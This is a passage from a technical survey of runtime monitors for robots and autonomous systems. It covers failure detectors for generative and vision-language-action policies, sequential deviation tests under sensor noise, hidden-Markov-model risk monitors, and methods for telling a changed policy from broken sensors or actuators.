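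The experiments also tested the thresholds on runs that did not resemble the calibration runs. In simulation, the thresholds still worked after the researchers raised the camera by 10 centimetres. On the real robot, the researchers crumpled the towel and put an unfamiliar spatula beside it, or replaced the usual cleaning towel with a green one. Under these changes, thresholds from normal runs sometimes flagged most runs, including successful ones. To address this, the researchers recalibrated on successful runs under the new conditions, which an operator can do only after learning what has changed.

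*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) introduces FIPER, a monitor meant to distinguish harmless novelty from failure by requiring two signs at once. It raises an alarm only if recent observations are unfamiliar and the policy's sampled actions are widely scattered, as measured by entropy. In five simulated and real environments, it was more accurate and faster than earlier monitors. Requiring both signs cannot produce more false alarms than either sign alone, whereas Sentinel's rule can. However, FIPER raises no alarm when the sampled actions are consistent but wrong, even if the observations are unfamiliar.

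### Reading the policy's internal activations

A vision-language-action model is a network that controls a robot in many tasks by following written instructions. Collecting calibration runs for every instruction is impractical, so a monitor has to work on tasks for which it has no calibration runs. In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) detect failures from the model's activations, the numbers the network computes between its input and an action. They found that activations from failing runs tend to cluster together, even across different tasks.

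SAFE is a small network that turns these activations into a failure score. The researchers trained it on both successful and failed runs, labeling each run as a whole, and calibrated its threshold on successful runs of the training tasks. They tested it with three models in two simulators and on a Franka robot arm with 13 tasks.

In simulation, the two versions of SAFE had average AUCs of 0.77 and 0.78 on unseen tasks. The best earlier approach, which measures distances between activations, reached 0.74. FAIL-Detect's logpZO score fell from 0.80 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on unseen ones. STAC averaged 0.65 where it could be used, but it was run with only ten sample plans instead of 256. SAFE adds less than a millisecond per step, but its conformal guarantee does not strictly apply to an unseen task, because the calibration runs come from other tasks.

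Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, address this mismatch by adding altered runs to both training and calibration. They put distracting objects in the scene, reword the instructions, and let the robot try again. They measure failure detection with the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures detected. On a real robot with new objects, clutter and changed lighting, the average F1 over nine threshold settings rose from 0.41 to 0.54 for one model and from 0.75 to 0.81 for another.

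However, because failures were common, a monitor that always predicted failure would have scored 0.73 and 0.77 on the same runs. For the first model, neither version beat this baseline on this measure. Rajaprakash and colleagues also note that their method does not restore the formal guarantee and may still fail under changes that the altered runs do not cover.

### Progress Probes

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, describe a way to check progress without a separate vision-language model or any examples of failure. Their probe is a weighted sum of a policy's activations that estimates how much of the task remains. The training labels require no human judgement, since at step t of a successful run of length T the remaining share is 1 − t/T. The monitor's score is

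s = estimated share remaining − (1 − t/μ),

where μ is the average length of a successful run. If successful runs take 100 steps on average, 40% of the task should remain at step 60. A robot that is stuck might still have an estimated 70% remaining, which gives a score of 0.3. Such a robot could pass STAC's check easily, because a robot that stays still can have very consistent plans.

Bhardwaj and colleagues trained the probe on 300 successful runs of six simulated tasks and tested it on 600 runs of a model called π0.5, half of which failed. They compared it with SAFE and with Robometer, a four-billion-parameter vision-language model that estimates a robot's progress from video. The table shows the share of failures each monitor had detected by different points in the run, with false alarms held to 5%.

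| Monitor | 25% of run | 50% | 75% | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Probes | 0% | 19% | 54% | 64% |
| SAFE, without memory | 0% | 8% | 41% | 77% |
| SAFE, with memory | 11% | 37% | 59% | 72% |
| Robometer, further trained on these tasks | 0% | 34% | 62% | 72% |

The probe takes 0.026 milliseconds per reading, compared with 550 for Robometer. Its AUC for separating successful runs from failed ones was 0.91, close to SAFE's 0.93, while STAC's was 0.48. Its AUC for identifying which moments of a run came after the failure was lower, at 0.79, compared with 0.89 for both the better version of SAFE and logpZO, which also learns only from successes. The probe's AUC stayed at 0.79 on unseen tasks, while logpZO's dropped to 0.57.

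Part of the probe's success may come from the use of elapsed time in its formula. At step 150 of the example above, the expected share remaining is −0.5, so the score is 0.5 even if the probe estimates that the task is complete. A failed run usually continues to the time limit, which raises its score whatever the activations contain. The comparison does not include a timer-only baseline, which would show how much the activations add.

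The results on a real Franka arm are less clear. For six tasks with 20 test runs each, the paper reports average AUCs of 0.78 for Progress Probes and 0.69 for logpZO, but the unweighted means of its per-task figures are 0.72 and 0.76, which puts logpZO ahead. When the researchers left the tested tasks out of training, the reported averages were 0.81 and 0.69, which match the per-task figures.

### When failure and deviation come apart

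The probe did worst on pouring coffee beans into a bowl without spilling any, where its AUC was 0.26, worse than guessing. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that beans can spill by chance even when the robot's actions are normal, and that a spill takes up little of the camera image. When beans spill by chance, the robot fails the task without deviating from the intended behaviour, so a monitor that examines only the robot's plans would have nothing to detect.

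A run can also count as a success when the robot behaves badly. In Close Box, for example, a robot can succeed by shutting all three lids even if it damages them. Agia and colleagues removed successful runs with unacceptable behaviour, such as jerky movement, from the calibration set by hand, because keeping them would have made this behaviour count as normal. Their selection works as a small unwritten specification. SAFE's training labels record only whether the robot completed the task, so a run that closed the box but broke a lid would teach the detector that such damage is compatible with success.

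This also affects how to interpret the false-alarm rates. Many of the successes that FAIL-Detect flagged on the real robot under changed conditions were slow or jerky, and Xu and colleagues suggest that some should perhaps count as failures. Whether those alarms were false depends on whether the operator only wanted the towel folded or also wanted the robot to fold it the way people had demonstrated.

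## How does sensor noise change what a monitor can conclude?

The sequential tests for stated policies assume that the monitor receives a correct record of every action, but real records contain errors. A sensor can record a slow pass as a fast one, a message can get lost, and two events can arrive in the wrong order. A monitor can often still use such a record, but it needs models of both the agent and the errors.

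### The inspection robot with a faulty speed sensor

Suppose the monitor's speed sensor gives the wrong reading at 10% of junctions, independently each time. The robot does not use this sensor, so the errors leave its behaviour unchanged, unlike the sensor errors in the artificial pancreas. A robot that slows down with probability p then produces a "slow" reading with probability

0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p.

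If a compliant robot slows at 90% of junctions and the sensor is right 90% of the time, the probability of a "slow" reading at a junction is 0.82. For a robot that slows at only 70% of junctions, it is 0.66. Half of the compliant robot's "fast" readings are errors, because it passes fast and is read correctly at 9% of junctions, and slows but is misread as fast at another 9%.

If the sensor's error rate is known, the monitor can bet with the probabilities 0.66 and 0.82 instead of 0.7 and 0.9. These bets are fair, so the limit on false alarms still holds, but each reading provides less evidence, and the KL divergence falls from 0.154 to about 0.073. At α = 0.01, the expected detection time rises from about 30 junctions to 63, ignoring overshoot.

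A monitor that ignores the errors has a worse problem. It still multiplies its wealth by 7/9 for a slow reading and by 3 for a fast one, so its expected payoff for a sound robot is

0.82 · 7/9 + 0.18 · 3 ≈ 1.18.

The expected wealth therefore grows by about 18% per reading, and Ville's inequality no longer applies. This growth comes from a few runs with very large gains, while in a typical run the wealth still drifts slowly downwards. But the chance that a sound robot ever sets off an alarm rises from at most 1% to between 71% and 76%. At an error rate of 15%, the wealth rises in a typical run too, and a sound robot sets off an alarm after about 100 junctions on average.

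| Sensor error rate | Junctions to detect the deviation, errors modelled | Growth of expected wealth per reading for a sound robot, errors ignored | Chance that a sound robot ever sets off an alarm, errors ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | 0% | 0.3–1% |
| 1% | 32 | 1.8% | 0.6–1.7% |
| 5% | 44 | 8.9% | 6–11% |
| 10% | 63 | 17.8% | 71–76% |
| 15% | 91 | 26.7% | 100% |

Noise also means that a single observed violation of a rule without exceptions no longer proves a deviation. Suppose the specification required the robot to slow down at every junction. Without noise, one fast pass would prove a deviation, and the monitor would need 3.3 junctions on average to detect a robot that slowed at only 70% of them. If 10% of readings are wrong, a compliant robot also produces some fast readings, and detection takes about 22 junctions.

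Engineers may know only that the error rate lies between 5% and 15%. A robot that follows the policy could then produce slow readings with any probability from 0.78 to 0.86. Using this range as a robust specification preserves the limit on false alarms, but if the true error rate is 10%, detecting the deviation takes about 122 junctions instead of 63.

### Keeping track of a hidden state

Independent errors are easy to handle because each junction is a separate case. Often, however, something unseen persists from one reading to the next, such as the position of a vehicle or dirt on a lens. A hidden Markov model describes this as an unseen state that changes at random and produces the readings. Forward filtering keeps a probability for each possible state, together called the belief, and updates it after each reading z:

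new belief in s′ = P(z | s′) · Σₛ belief(s) · P(s′ | s) / total.

The sum predicts where the system has moved, the factor P(z | s′) accounts for the reading, and dividing by the total over all states makes the probabilities add up to 1.

*Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Torfah and Seshia, 2021) gives the example of an aircraft about to land while a maintenance vehicle is near the runway. The aircraft's perception system reports the vehicle's position, and becomes more accurate as the aircraft approaches. The vehicle starts beside the runway, and by the time of the second reading it is equally likely to be still there or on the runway. The second reading places it on the runway. The probability of that reading is 1/3 if the vehicle is still beside the runway and 3/4 if it is on the runway. Multiplying each by 1/2 gives 1/6 and 3/8, and dividing these by their sum,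 13/24, gives 4/13 and 9/13, so the probability that the vehicle is on the runway is about 69%. If a third reading places the vehicle on the far side, the probability that it is still on the runway drops to 0.0001.

The total is the reading's probability under the model, given the earlier readings. To test for a deviation, a monitor can run one filter for the specified agent and another for a suspected alternative, and divide the second total by the first at every step. These ratios are fair bets against the specification, so the earlier limit on false alarms still holds when the state is hidden, provided that the model of the specified agent and its sensors is correct.

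### Which hidden processes can a monitor distinguish?

Kiefer and Sistla (2016), in *Distinguishing Hidden Markov Chains*, study when a monitor can tell which of two known processes produced a single sequence of readings. They call two processes distinguishable if some monitor can keep the probability of a mistake below any chosen level above zero. An algorithm can check this in time polynomial in the size of the models.

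Two processes are distinguishable exactly when some property of the infinite record has probability 1 under one process and 0 under the other. With 10% sensor errors, the inspection robot's long-run share of slow readings is 82% if the robot is sound and 66% if it deviates, so this share distinguishes the two cases. The order of the readings can also matter, as in the earlier example of an agent that reverses its probabilities at odd and even steps.

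Independent sensor errors at a known rate make the robots harder to distinguish, but only a rate of exactly 50% makes them indistinguishable. In one of Kiefer and Sistla's examples, one process outputs a symbol with probability 1/2 + δ and another with probability 1/2 − δ, and the number of readings needed to distinguish them is proportional to 1/δ². If a sensor flips a share e of the readings, δ is multiplied by 1 − 2e. An error rate of 10% multiplies the number of readings needed by about 1.6, and a rate of 40% multiplies it by 25.

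Some processes differ but cannot be distinguished from a single run. Suppose the robot chooses one of two patrol routes at start-up and keeps to it for the whole run. Its specification gives the left route a probability of 0.5, but a fault has raised this to 0.9. A run on the left route is 1.8 times as likely under the fault as under the specification, and watching the rest of the run adds no evidence. To detect the fault, a monitor has to combine evidence across runs, and it would need about 13 start-ups at α = 0.01.

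The same theory covers a single system that may break down at an unseen moment. Kiefer and Sistla take the groups of states that the system can never leave once entered, label each group good or bad, and ask whether a monitor can eventually tell from the readings which kind the system has entered. They show that this problem is equivalent to distinguishing two processes, one that behaves like the faulty system and one that behaves like the correct one.

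A hidden state can also make the evidence jump. In another example, one process starts with "a" and then outputs "a" or "b" with equal probability. The other may enter a hidden state in which it outputs only "a". After ten "a"s in a row, the evidence favours the second process by 256 to 1. If the next symbol is "b", the evidence favours the first by about 58 to 1, because the second process cannot have entered that hidden state. The jump grows without limit as the run of "a"s gets longer.

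The delay bound of Gauthier and colleagues does not apply here because it requires a limit on how much one observation can change the log wealth. Kiefer and Sistla prove that, for distinguishable processes, the average delay still grows only with the logarithm of the alarm threshold, but their explicit bound is far too loose for planning. For two processes that output a given symbol with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 respectively, and a false-alarm limit of 1%, the bound is about 12,000 readings, while an estimate from the KL divergence is about 14.

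### Estimating the risk of the current state

Many safety monitors use the belief to estimate danger instead of testing a policy. Junges and colleagues assign a risk to each state, such as the probability of a crash within a fixed number of steps. The risk of a record is the average risk of the states the system might now be in, weighted by the belief.

This is straightforward if the model gives a probability for every change of state. But the probability that the driver of the maintenance vehicle will wait rather than cross may be unknown. The monitor then has to consider every way the driver might choose and report the highest risk. Each choice can lead to a different belief, so the monitor has to keep a set of beliefs. Junges and colleagues construct models with 2n + 1 states for which this set contains 2ⁿ beliefs that the monitor cannot discard in advance, or more than a million beliefs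 for a model with 41 states.

A monitor cannot safely ignore improbable states. In one small example, a monitor that rounds a state's probability from 1/4 down to zero concludes that the next reading was impossible.

The researchers instead unroll the model, making one copy of its states for each reading. The algorithm sends every path that contradicts a reading back to the start, then computes the highest probability of reaching danger. The computing time grows only polynomially, but the unrolled model gets longer with every reading. They compared this method with an improved form of filtering on 50 simulated records per task, allowing one second for each reading. The table shows how many records each method handled up to the 500th reading.

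| Task | States in the model | Filtering | Unrolling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing, sensor with one state | 20,910 | 50 | 50 |
| Landing, sensor that switches between two states | 20,232 | 0 | 50 |
| Landing, larger model with a two-state sensor | 41,820 | 0 | 11 |
| Avoiding a robot whose intention is hidden | 377,101 | 50 | 45 |
| Avoiding a robot that is visible only at close range | 2,161 | 1 | 49 |

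The number of hidden states that fitted the readings mattered more than the size of the model. Filtering worked on the largest model but failed on the smallest, and in the landing task a sensor with its own changing state was enough to make it fail. With a faster numerical solver, unrolling could handle all 50 records in the larger landing model.

### Monitors computed in advance

A small device may not have time for such calculations while the agent works. In *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models*, van der Maas and Junges (2025) instead compute a finite automaton beforehand. This simple machine changes state with each reading and raises an alarm in some states.

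In one example, a car may be on a dry road, on ice or off the road. Its sensor recognizes a dry road but reads "icy" both on ice and off the road. After the readings "dry, icy", the probability that the car has left the road is 10%. After "dry, icy, icy", it rises to 13/22, or about 59%, because the possible histories that end off the road have a total probability of 13/40 and those that end on it have a total of 9/40. With an alarm threshold of 25% and at most three readings, the monitor only has to raise an alarm after two icy readings in a row, so it doesn't need to calculate probabilities at run time.

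Checking that such an automaton gives the right verdict on every record up to a fixed length is coNP-complete, which makes it about as hard as proving that a logical formula can never be true. The researchers' program nevertheless handled some large cases. It took six seconds to verify a monitor for a robot that has to recharge its battery, covering about 10²² possible records of up to ten readings. Longer records can slow verification more than larger models do. In a three-state version of the icy-road task, verification took at most a second for ten readings but about 21 minutes for 25.

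In 6 of 38 benchmarks, a monitor trained with up to 100,000 sampled records per check, instead of a proof, missed alarms it should have raised. Sampling easily overlooks rare dangerous records. The proof, however, covers only the hidden Markov model, so a verified monitor can still be wrong about a real car if the model's probabilities are wrong.

*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* describes a monitor whose model has a learned range for each probability instead of a single estimate. The monitor reports the highest risk consistent with those ranges. In a small example, a sensor reading fits both a safe and an unsafe state, and the probability of the unsafe state is between 0.1 and 0.3, so the monitor reports a risk of 0.3. If the alarm threshold were 0.25, this monitor would raise an alarm, but one that used a single estimate of 0.2 would not.

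In a task where one robot watches another, a monitor using single estimates underestimated the risk of almost half of the records, while a monitor using ranges almost always overestimated it. The difference mattered most in a benchmark with rarely visited regions, where the monitor using single estimates rated some very dangerous records as nearly safe. The ranges also made the monitor slower. In one task, each estimate took 20 milliseconds, compared with 1.8 milliseconds without ranges.

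The value of this caution depends on how accurate the ranges and the list of states are. The paper proves that the ranges converge to the true probabilities as data accumulate, but not how likely they are to contain those probabilities after a given number of runs. When the researchers withheld some variables from the learner, the monitor with ranges also underestimated the risk in a simulated game of snakes and ladders. On the larger of the landing tasks, every learning method they used either failed to finish within 12 hours or produced estimates far from the ideal ones.

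### Why high risk is not the same as deviation

A risk monitor and a deviation monitor can disagree without either being wrong, because deviation and harm can occur separately. For example, the car on the icy road reaches a 59% risk while behaving exactly as its model predicts.

The risk estimate still depends on the agent following its policy, because the filter's model includes the agent's controller. Suppose the monitor receives a "fast" reading from the inspection robot's sensor, which is wrong 10% of the time. If the robot follows its specification, the probability that it really passed fast is 50%. If it now slows at only 70% of junctions, the probability is 79%, but a filter built on the specification still gives 50%. The monitor therefore underestimates the risk when the agent misbehaves. A deviation test on the same readings would detect the change after about 63 junctions, and its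 alarm would also be a reason to distrust the risk estimates.

### Missing readings

Missing readings do little harm if they are unrelated to the agent's action. If 30% of the robot's readings disappear at random and the rest are correct, the monitor can skip the missing ones. Detection then takes about 43 junctions instead of 30, but the limit on false alarms still holds.

Gaps are more dangerous when they depend on the action. Suppose the sensor records every slow pass but misses half of the fast ones because the robot leaves its view too quickly. If the robot slows at 70% of junctions, about 82% of the recorded readings are slow. A monitor that skips the gaps tends to lose wealth, and in about four runs out of ten it never raises an alarm.

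The monitor can solve this by treating a missing reading as a third possible reading with its own probability. In this example, only fast passes produce missing readings, so a missing reading triples the monitor's wealth, as a fast reading does. The expected detection time returns to 30 junctions, the same as with no missing data.

A lost event can also shift the rest of the record. If the monitor numbers events in order of arrival, every action after the lost event appears one step too early. Under the earlier policy, which gives an action a probability of 0.9 at odd steps and 0.1 at even steps, an agent that follows the policy then appears to have swapped the two probabilities. Numbering events at the source prevents this, because the monitor can detect where one is missing.

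### Which rules survive an unreliable record?

Noise raises a similar problem for yes-or-no rules, where it can make a verdict uncertain. In *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026) describe four basic faults: an event disappears, changes into another event, appears twice, or swaps places with its neighbour. Messages from the Mars Science Laboratory, for example, sometimes arrive out of order.

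Under an existing definition, a verdict on the received record is trustworthy if the record the sender transmitted would always have led to the same verdict. Whether a verdict is trustworthy therefore depends on both the rule and the fault.

| Rule for a robot | Events may disappear | Events may repeat | Neighbouring events may swap | Events may change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never enter the closed corridor | Trust "violated" only | Trust every verdict | Trust every verdict | Trust no verdict |
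| Make at most two emergency stops | Trust "violated" only | Trust "not yet violated" only | Trust every verdict | Trust no verdict |
| Do not open the door before unlocking it | Trust no verdict | Trust every verdict | Trust no verdict | Trust no verdict |

If sensor noise can only remove events, a recorded entry into the closed corridor must have happened, but the lack of a recorded entry doesn't prove that the robot stayed out. If the monitor receives "open" without an earlier "unlock", the robot may not have unlocked the door, or the unlock message may have been lost. Lost events can also lead to a verdict of "unknown" when a complete record might have settled the question.

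A limit on the number of faults can restore some certainty. Ferguson and colleagues prove that if at most l readings have changed, a monitor can be sure that an event happened at least k times only if it receives at least k + l reports of it. Suppose a robot breaks its rule by making three or more emergency stops, and up to two readings may be wrong. Five or more reported stops prove a violation, and no reported stops prove that there were fewer than three. With one to four reports, the monitor must answer "unknown".

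Sensor errors usually have a known rate but no fixed maximum number, so the monitor can only be nearly certain. With an error rate of 10%, for example, the chance that more than 18 of 100 readings are wrong is below 1%. An operator who accepts that risk can use the counting rule with l = 18, but the range of counts that gives no clear verdict is then very wide. Where the specification gives probabilities, a likelihood ratio uses the same readings much more efficiently.

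A monitor can sometimes draw a conclusion from two unreliable channels that it could not draw from either alone. Suppose one channel may have swapped a single pair of neighbouring events and another may have changed a single event. Both report "unlock, open, enter". The monitor cannot establish the order from the first channel alone, or any particular event from the second alone. From both reports, it can conclude that the robot first unlocked the door and then opened it. The third event remains uncertain because the first channel may have swapped it with the next event and the second may have changed it to "enter".

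Ferguson and colleagues' framework covers the order of events but not their timing. For a deadline, the monitor can apply the same idea to intervals. Say a pilot must read back an instruction within 10 seconds, and the measured delay may be off by up to 2 seconds. A measurement of 7 seconds shows that the readback was in time, and one of 13 seconds shows that it was late. Between 8 and 12 seconds, the verdict is "unknown". For risk estimates, van der Maas and Junges point to a 2024 method by Badings and colleagues for Markov models with imprecisely timed observations. The method handles the uncertain times by accepting an overestimate.

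Drawing conclusions from a noisy record requires some knowledge of the faults. Ferguson and colleagues show that enough losses, changes and repetitions can turn any non-empty record into any other. Without a limit on the number of faults or an estimate of their probabilities, the monitor has to return "unknown" whatever record it receives.

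## Can a monitor tell a misbehaving agent from a broken sensor or machine?

A monitor can allow for random sensor errors if their rate is known. A malfunction is harder to handle because nobody knows beforehand when it will begin or how it will affect the readings. Suppose the inspection robot's speed sensor starts to show the robot slowing down at 70% of junctions instead of the specified 90%. The cause could be a software update that changed the policy, brakes that fail on two of every nine commands, a sensor that misses two of every nine slow passes, or a floor so wet that the robot skids on two of every nine attempts to brake.

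| Cause | Slow-downs commanded | Slow-downs that happen | "Slow" readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed policy | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Failed actuator (brakes) | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| Failed sensor | 90% | 90% | 70% |
| Changed environment (wet floor) | 90% | 70% | 70% |

A monitor that receives only the readings in the last column raises an alarm after about 30 junctions in all four cases. The word "deviation" can also mislead, because it can refer to a broken machine. *Identifying sensing deviations*, a University of York guide for designers of autonomous systems, uses an underwater glider that had lost a wing as its example of a deviation.

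### Why the readings alone cannot settle it

Suppose two causes, A and B, give every possible record of readings the same probability. A diagnostic procedure turns each record into a verdict, so it must reach the verdict "A" with the same probability, v, whichever is the real cause. It is wrong with probability 1 − v if the cause is A and with probability v if the cause is B. The two error rates add to 1, as they would if the verdict were decided by a coin toss.

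More data does not help, because the likelihood ratio between the two causes stays at 1. If a sensor fault was three times as likely as a faulty update before the alarm, it is still three times as likely after a million junctions. *Stochastic Distinguishability of Markovian Trajectories* (2024) uses the KL divergence between the whole trajectories of two random processes to measure how well an observer can tell them apart, and here that divergence is zero.

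An alarm is therefore evidence that at least one of the policy, the machine, the sensor and the surroundings differs from its description in the specification. Identifying which one requires information that the readings do not contain.

### Sensors that stick

A stuck sensor can make a monitor's evidence badly wrong if the monitor assumes the sensor works. If the sensor is stuck on "slowed", each reading multiplies the monitor's wealth by 7/9, or about 0.78. After 100 junctions, the wealth is about a hundred-billionth of its starting value, which looks like overwhelming evidence of compliance even if the robot has not slowed down once. If a technician then replaces the sensor and the robot slows at 70% of junctions, the monitor needs about 190 more junctions to raise an alarm, instead of 30. Restarting the evidence with CUSUM removes this extra delay, but it cannot produce an alarm while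 the sensor is stuck.

The earlier monitor with five candidate policies does better because one of those policies is to always slow down. It raises an alarm after 59 junctions, but a robot that really did slow down every time would produce the same 59 readings.

A sensor stuck on "did not slow" has the opposite effect. Each reading triples the wealth, which reaches 81 after four readings and 243 after five, so at α = 0.01 the alarm comes at the fifth junction. The alarm is statistically sound, since a compliant robot with a working sensor would produce those five readings only once in 100,000 tries, but an operator could still be wrong to conclude that the robot had stopped braking.

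Raw data can sometimes expose a stuck sensor. Noise makes a working speed sensor's readings vary slightly, while a stuck sensor may repeat the same value to the last decimal place. A monitor that stores only "slow" or "fast" does not record this difference.

### Commands and second sensors

A log of the controller's commands can distinguish a changed policy from the other three causes, because of the four, only a changed policy lowers the share of commanded slow-downs. The monitor should also log the controller's inputs, because if a faulty map sensor makes the robot miss some junctions, the robot will command fewer slow-downs even though its policy hasn't changed.

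A second speed sensor lets the monitor distinguish a failed sensor from the other causes. Suppose two working sensors disagree at 2% of junctions. If one starts missing two of every nine slow passes, they will disagree at about 20%, and a sequential test of the disagreements will detect this after about 15 junctions at α = 0.01. The test does not show which sensor is wrong, so many machines have a third. The sensors also have to fail independently. Two cameras behind the same window would not, because dirt on the window would affect both.

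Even with both additions, the monitor can't tell worn brakes from a wet floor, because their rows in the table are identical. If a second robot skids at the same junctions, the floor is the more likely cause.

### Testing the errors of a physical model

Extra sensors add expense and weight, so engineers often compare readings with the predictions of a physical model instead. The standard tool is the Kalman filter, which works like the forward filter in the previous section but tracks continuous quantities with normally distributed noise rather than a list of hidden states.

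Let x be the robot's speed, u the commanded braking and z the sensor reading:

xₜ = a·xₜ₋₁ + b·uₜ + wₜ,  zₜ = xₜ + vₜ.

The numbers a and b describe how speed carries over and how it responds to braking. The noise terms w and v have mean zero and variances Q and R. If the last estimate was x̂ₜ₋₁, with error variance P, the filter predicts a speed of a·x̂ₜ₋₁ + b·uₜ. Subtracting this from the reading gives the residual:

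rₜ = a·(xₜ₋₁ − x̂ₜ₋₁) + wₜ + vₜ.

The three terms are independent, so their variances add up:

S = a²P + Q + R.

If the model is correct, r/√S has a standard normal distribution, so r²/S has a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom and exceeds 6.63 only 1% of the time. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives a version of this statistic for several readings at once. It recommends setting a threshold on each value to catch gross errors and tracking a moving average for each sensor to detect slow degradation.

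Suppose the model predicts a speed of 0.5 metres per second after braking, with √S = 0.05, and the sensor reads 0.7. Then r²/S is 16, which a correct model would exceed about once in 16,000 readings. If growing noise had instead raised the variance of the residual by half, a single reading would still fall below the 1% threshold about 96% of the time. But the average of r²/S over 100 readings would be about 1.5, whereas a sound system would average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.14.

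The prediction is based on the commanded action, so the residual stays normal when the robot correctly carries out a wrong command. Unusual commands with normal residuals therefore point to the policy, while normal commands with large residuals point to the machine, the sensor or the surroundings.

A residual of 0.2 metres per second could still come from weak brakes or from a sensor that reads too high. The monitor can tell these apart if it also measures a related quantity, such as travel time. If the brakes are weak and the robot is travelling at 0.7 metres per second, it reaches a marker 10 metres away in about 14 seconds, rather than the 20 it would take at 0.5 with a faulty sensor.

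### A model for each fault

Engineers can also write a separate model for each fault and check which one explains the readings. *Guaranteed Fault Detection and Isolation for Switched Affine Models* (2017) states when this is certain to work, for models that each allow only certain sequences of readings. Every pair of fault models must become distinguishable after a finite number of readings, and the pair that takes longest to distinguish determines the time needed. *Geometric Fault Identification via Mirror Descent Learning* (2026) proves that no fixed linear combination of the outputs and their rates of change can isolate a fault in a given state if its effects there overlap with those of other faults.

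A faulty thruster and a faulty sensor can produce the same ratio when a monitor compares what a spacecraft achieves with each movement to what it should have achieved. *Information-Driven Fault Detection and Identification for Multi-Agent Spacecraft Systems* (2025) uses this comparison and concludes that a ratio above 1 indicates a thruster fault and a ratio below 1 indicates a sensor fault. In its example, a thruster turns a commanded step of 0.1 into 0.15, a ratio of 1.5, and a degraded sensor gives a ratio of 0.7. But by the paper's own formulas, a thruster that delivers only 70% of each step also gives 0.7.

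*A Hybrid Automata Approach for Monitoring the Patient in the Loop* (Beneyto, Puig and colleagues, 2021) applies separate models to the artificial pancreas. Ávila and Martínez had simulated pump and sensor faults, but their single surprise value could not distinguish the two. Beneyto and colleagues look at the patient, who acts as a sensor when announcing meals and as an actuator when eating the carbohydrates that the controller recommends. Patients can fail as sensors by misjudging a meal, or as actuators by skipping the recommended snack. Exercise changes the controlled system itself, because it makes insulin work more strongly.

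The monitor runs four Kalman-type filters, which model rest, meals, exercise and recommended snacks. Each filter predicts a range for the next glucose reading, and a reading outside that range is inconsistent with the filter's model. A hybrid automaton, a model that switches between modes with different dynamics, uses the pattern of inconsistencies to determine whether to move to one of three normal or three faulty modes. When two modes produce the same pattern, the monitor uses other information, such as the patient's announcements or the direction in which glucose is moving.

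The researchers tested it on ten virtual adults in four simulations of four days each.

| Event | Number | Detected | Average time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meal | 480 | 96.0% | 13 minutes |
| Exercise | 20 | 100% | 55 minutes |
| Skipped snack before exercise | 10 | 80% | 17 minutes |
| Meal misjudged by 60% | 160 | 45.6% | 28 minutes |

The high figure for meals is largely due to the patients' announcements, which triggered the switch to the meal mode. Misjudged meals were the hardest to detect, with 87 missed and 20 false alarms. Beneyto and colleagues explain that a controller working from glucose readings corrects for small errors by itself, which hides them from the monitor. In both cases where a skipped snack went undetected, the monitor switched straight to the exercise mode, so it detected the change in the body but missed the patient's error.

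### Checking what a camera sensor receives

It is hard to write a physical model of a sensor that uses a neural network to turn camera images into measurements. *SAFE-OCC* (Pulsipher, Coutinho and colleagues, 2022) uses a novelty detector to judge whether such a network is reliable on the current image. The detector uses the features that the network extracts from the image, because a detector with its own features might react to differences that do not affect the measurement. The method is unrelated to the SAFE detector for robot policies.

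In one experiment, seven networks were trained to read the angle of a simulated pendulum. One was trained only on clear images, and each of the others was also trained on images with one kind of disturbance, such as blur, fog or a partly blocked view. Two detectors checked each network, one using its first layer of features and the other its last. For the network trained on clear images, the first-layer detector flagged every blurred image but only 75% of the blocked ones. The last-layer detector flagged every blocked image but none of the blurred ones. On clear images, the false-alarm rate was 1.4% for the first-layer detector and 2.7% for the last-layer detector, so running both is reasonable.

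Even together, the two detectors flagged at most about 40% of the noisy images, although the noise made the fog-trained network's errors 13 times as large as on clear images.

In a second test, a controller balanced a pole on a cart using a network trained on clear and foggy images. The researchers disturbed the images after 150 steps. The detector raised no alarm for fog, which did no harm, but it flagged splatters and blocked views, which both made the pole fall. An operator could then attribute the fall to the camera instead of the controller, although the researchers ran each condition only once.

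An alarm from SAFE-OCC doesn't show whether the camera is faulty or is working and has captured something new. The detector scores each image separately, so it would also miss a frozen video feed, the camera equivalent of a stuck sensor, if the frozen image looked normal.

### Detecting a faulty sensor and working without it

*Fault-tolerant Control of Robot Manipulators with Sensory Faults using Unbiased Active Inference* (Baioumy, Pezzato et al., 2021) presents a controller that diagnoses its own sensors. It uses active inference, in which a robot estimates its state and chooses its actions by minimizing a single quantity, here mainly a weighted sum of squared prediction errors. Each sensor's weight, called its precision, represents how reliable the sensor is assumed to be.

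An older version of the controller could produce large prediction errors even when every sensor worked. It pulled the estimate of the robot's position towards the target, so a sudden change of target, or a collision that held the arm in place, looked like a sensor fault. The new version does not use the target in the estimate.

The monitor raises an alarm when the residuals are too far from their normal average, with the distance scaled by their usual spread. The threshold comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any noise distribution with a known mean and spread, but this makes the threshold much higher than normally distributed noise requires. For two readings and a false-alarm limit of 1% per check, the inequality sets the threshold for the squared distance at 200, while the chi-squared test for normal noise sets it at 9.2.

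The main estimate combines joint encoders and a camera, so a fault in either one affects all the residuals. Baioumy and colleagues therefore run two more estimators, one without the camera and one with only the camera. They froze one encoder on a simulated two-joint arm after eight seconds. The controller excluded the encoders' position readings within 60 milliseconds, and the affected joint finished within 0.2 degrees of its target, compared with almost 10 degrees without the exclusion.

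A follow-up, *Towards Stochastic Fault-Tolerant Control Using Precision Learning and Active Inference* (Baioumy, Pezzato and colleagues, 2022), drops the threshold and gradually gives a sensor less weight as its errors grow. For the joint with the frozen encoder, this reduced the mean squared error of the estimated position from 0.0036 to 0.000054, though excluding the sensor outright reduced it to 0.000006. The gradual method also doesn't warn the user that anything is broken, so the robot may work well until its second sensor fails too.

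### Naming the broken sensor on a walking robot

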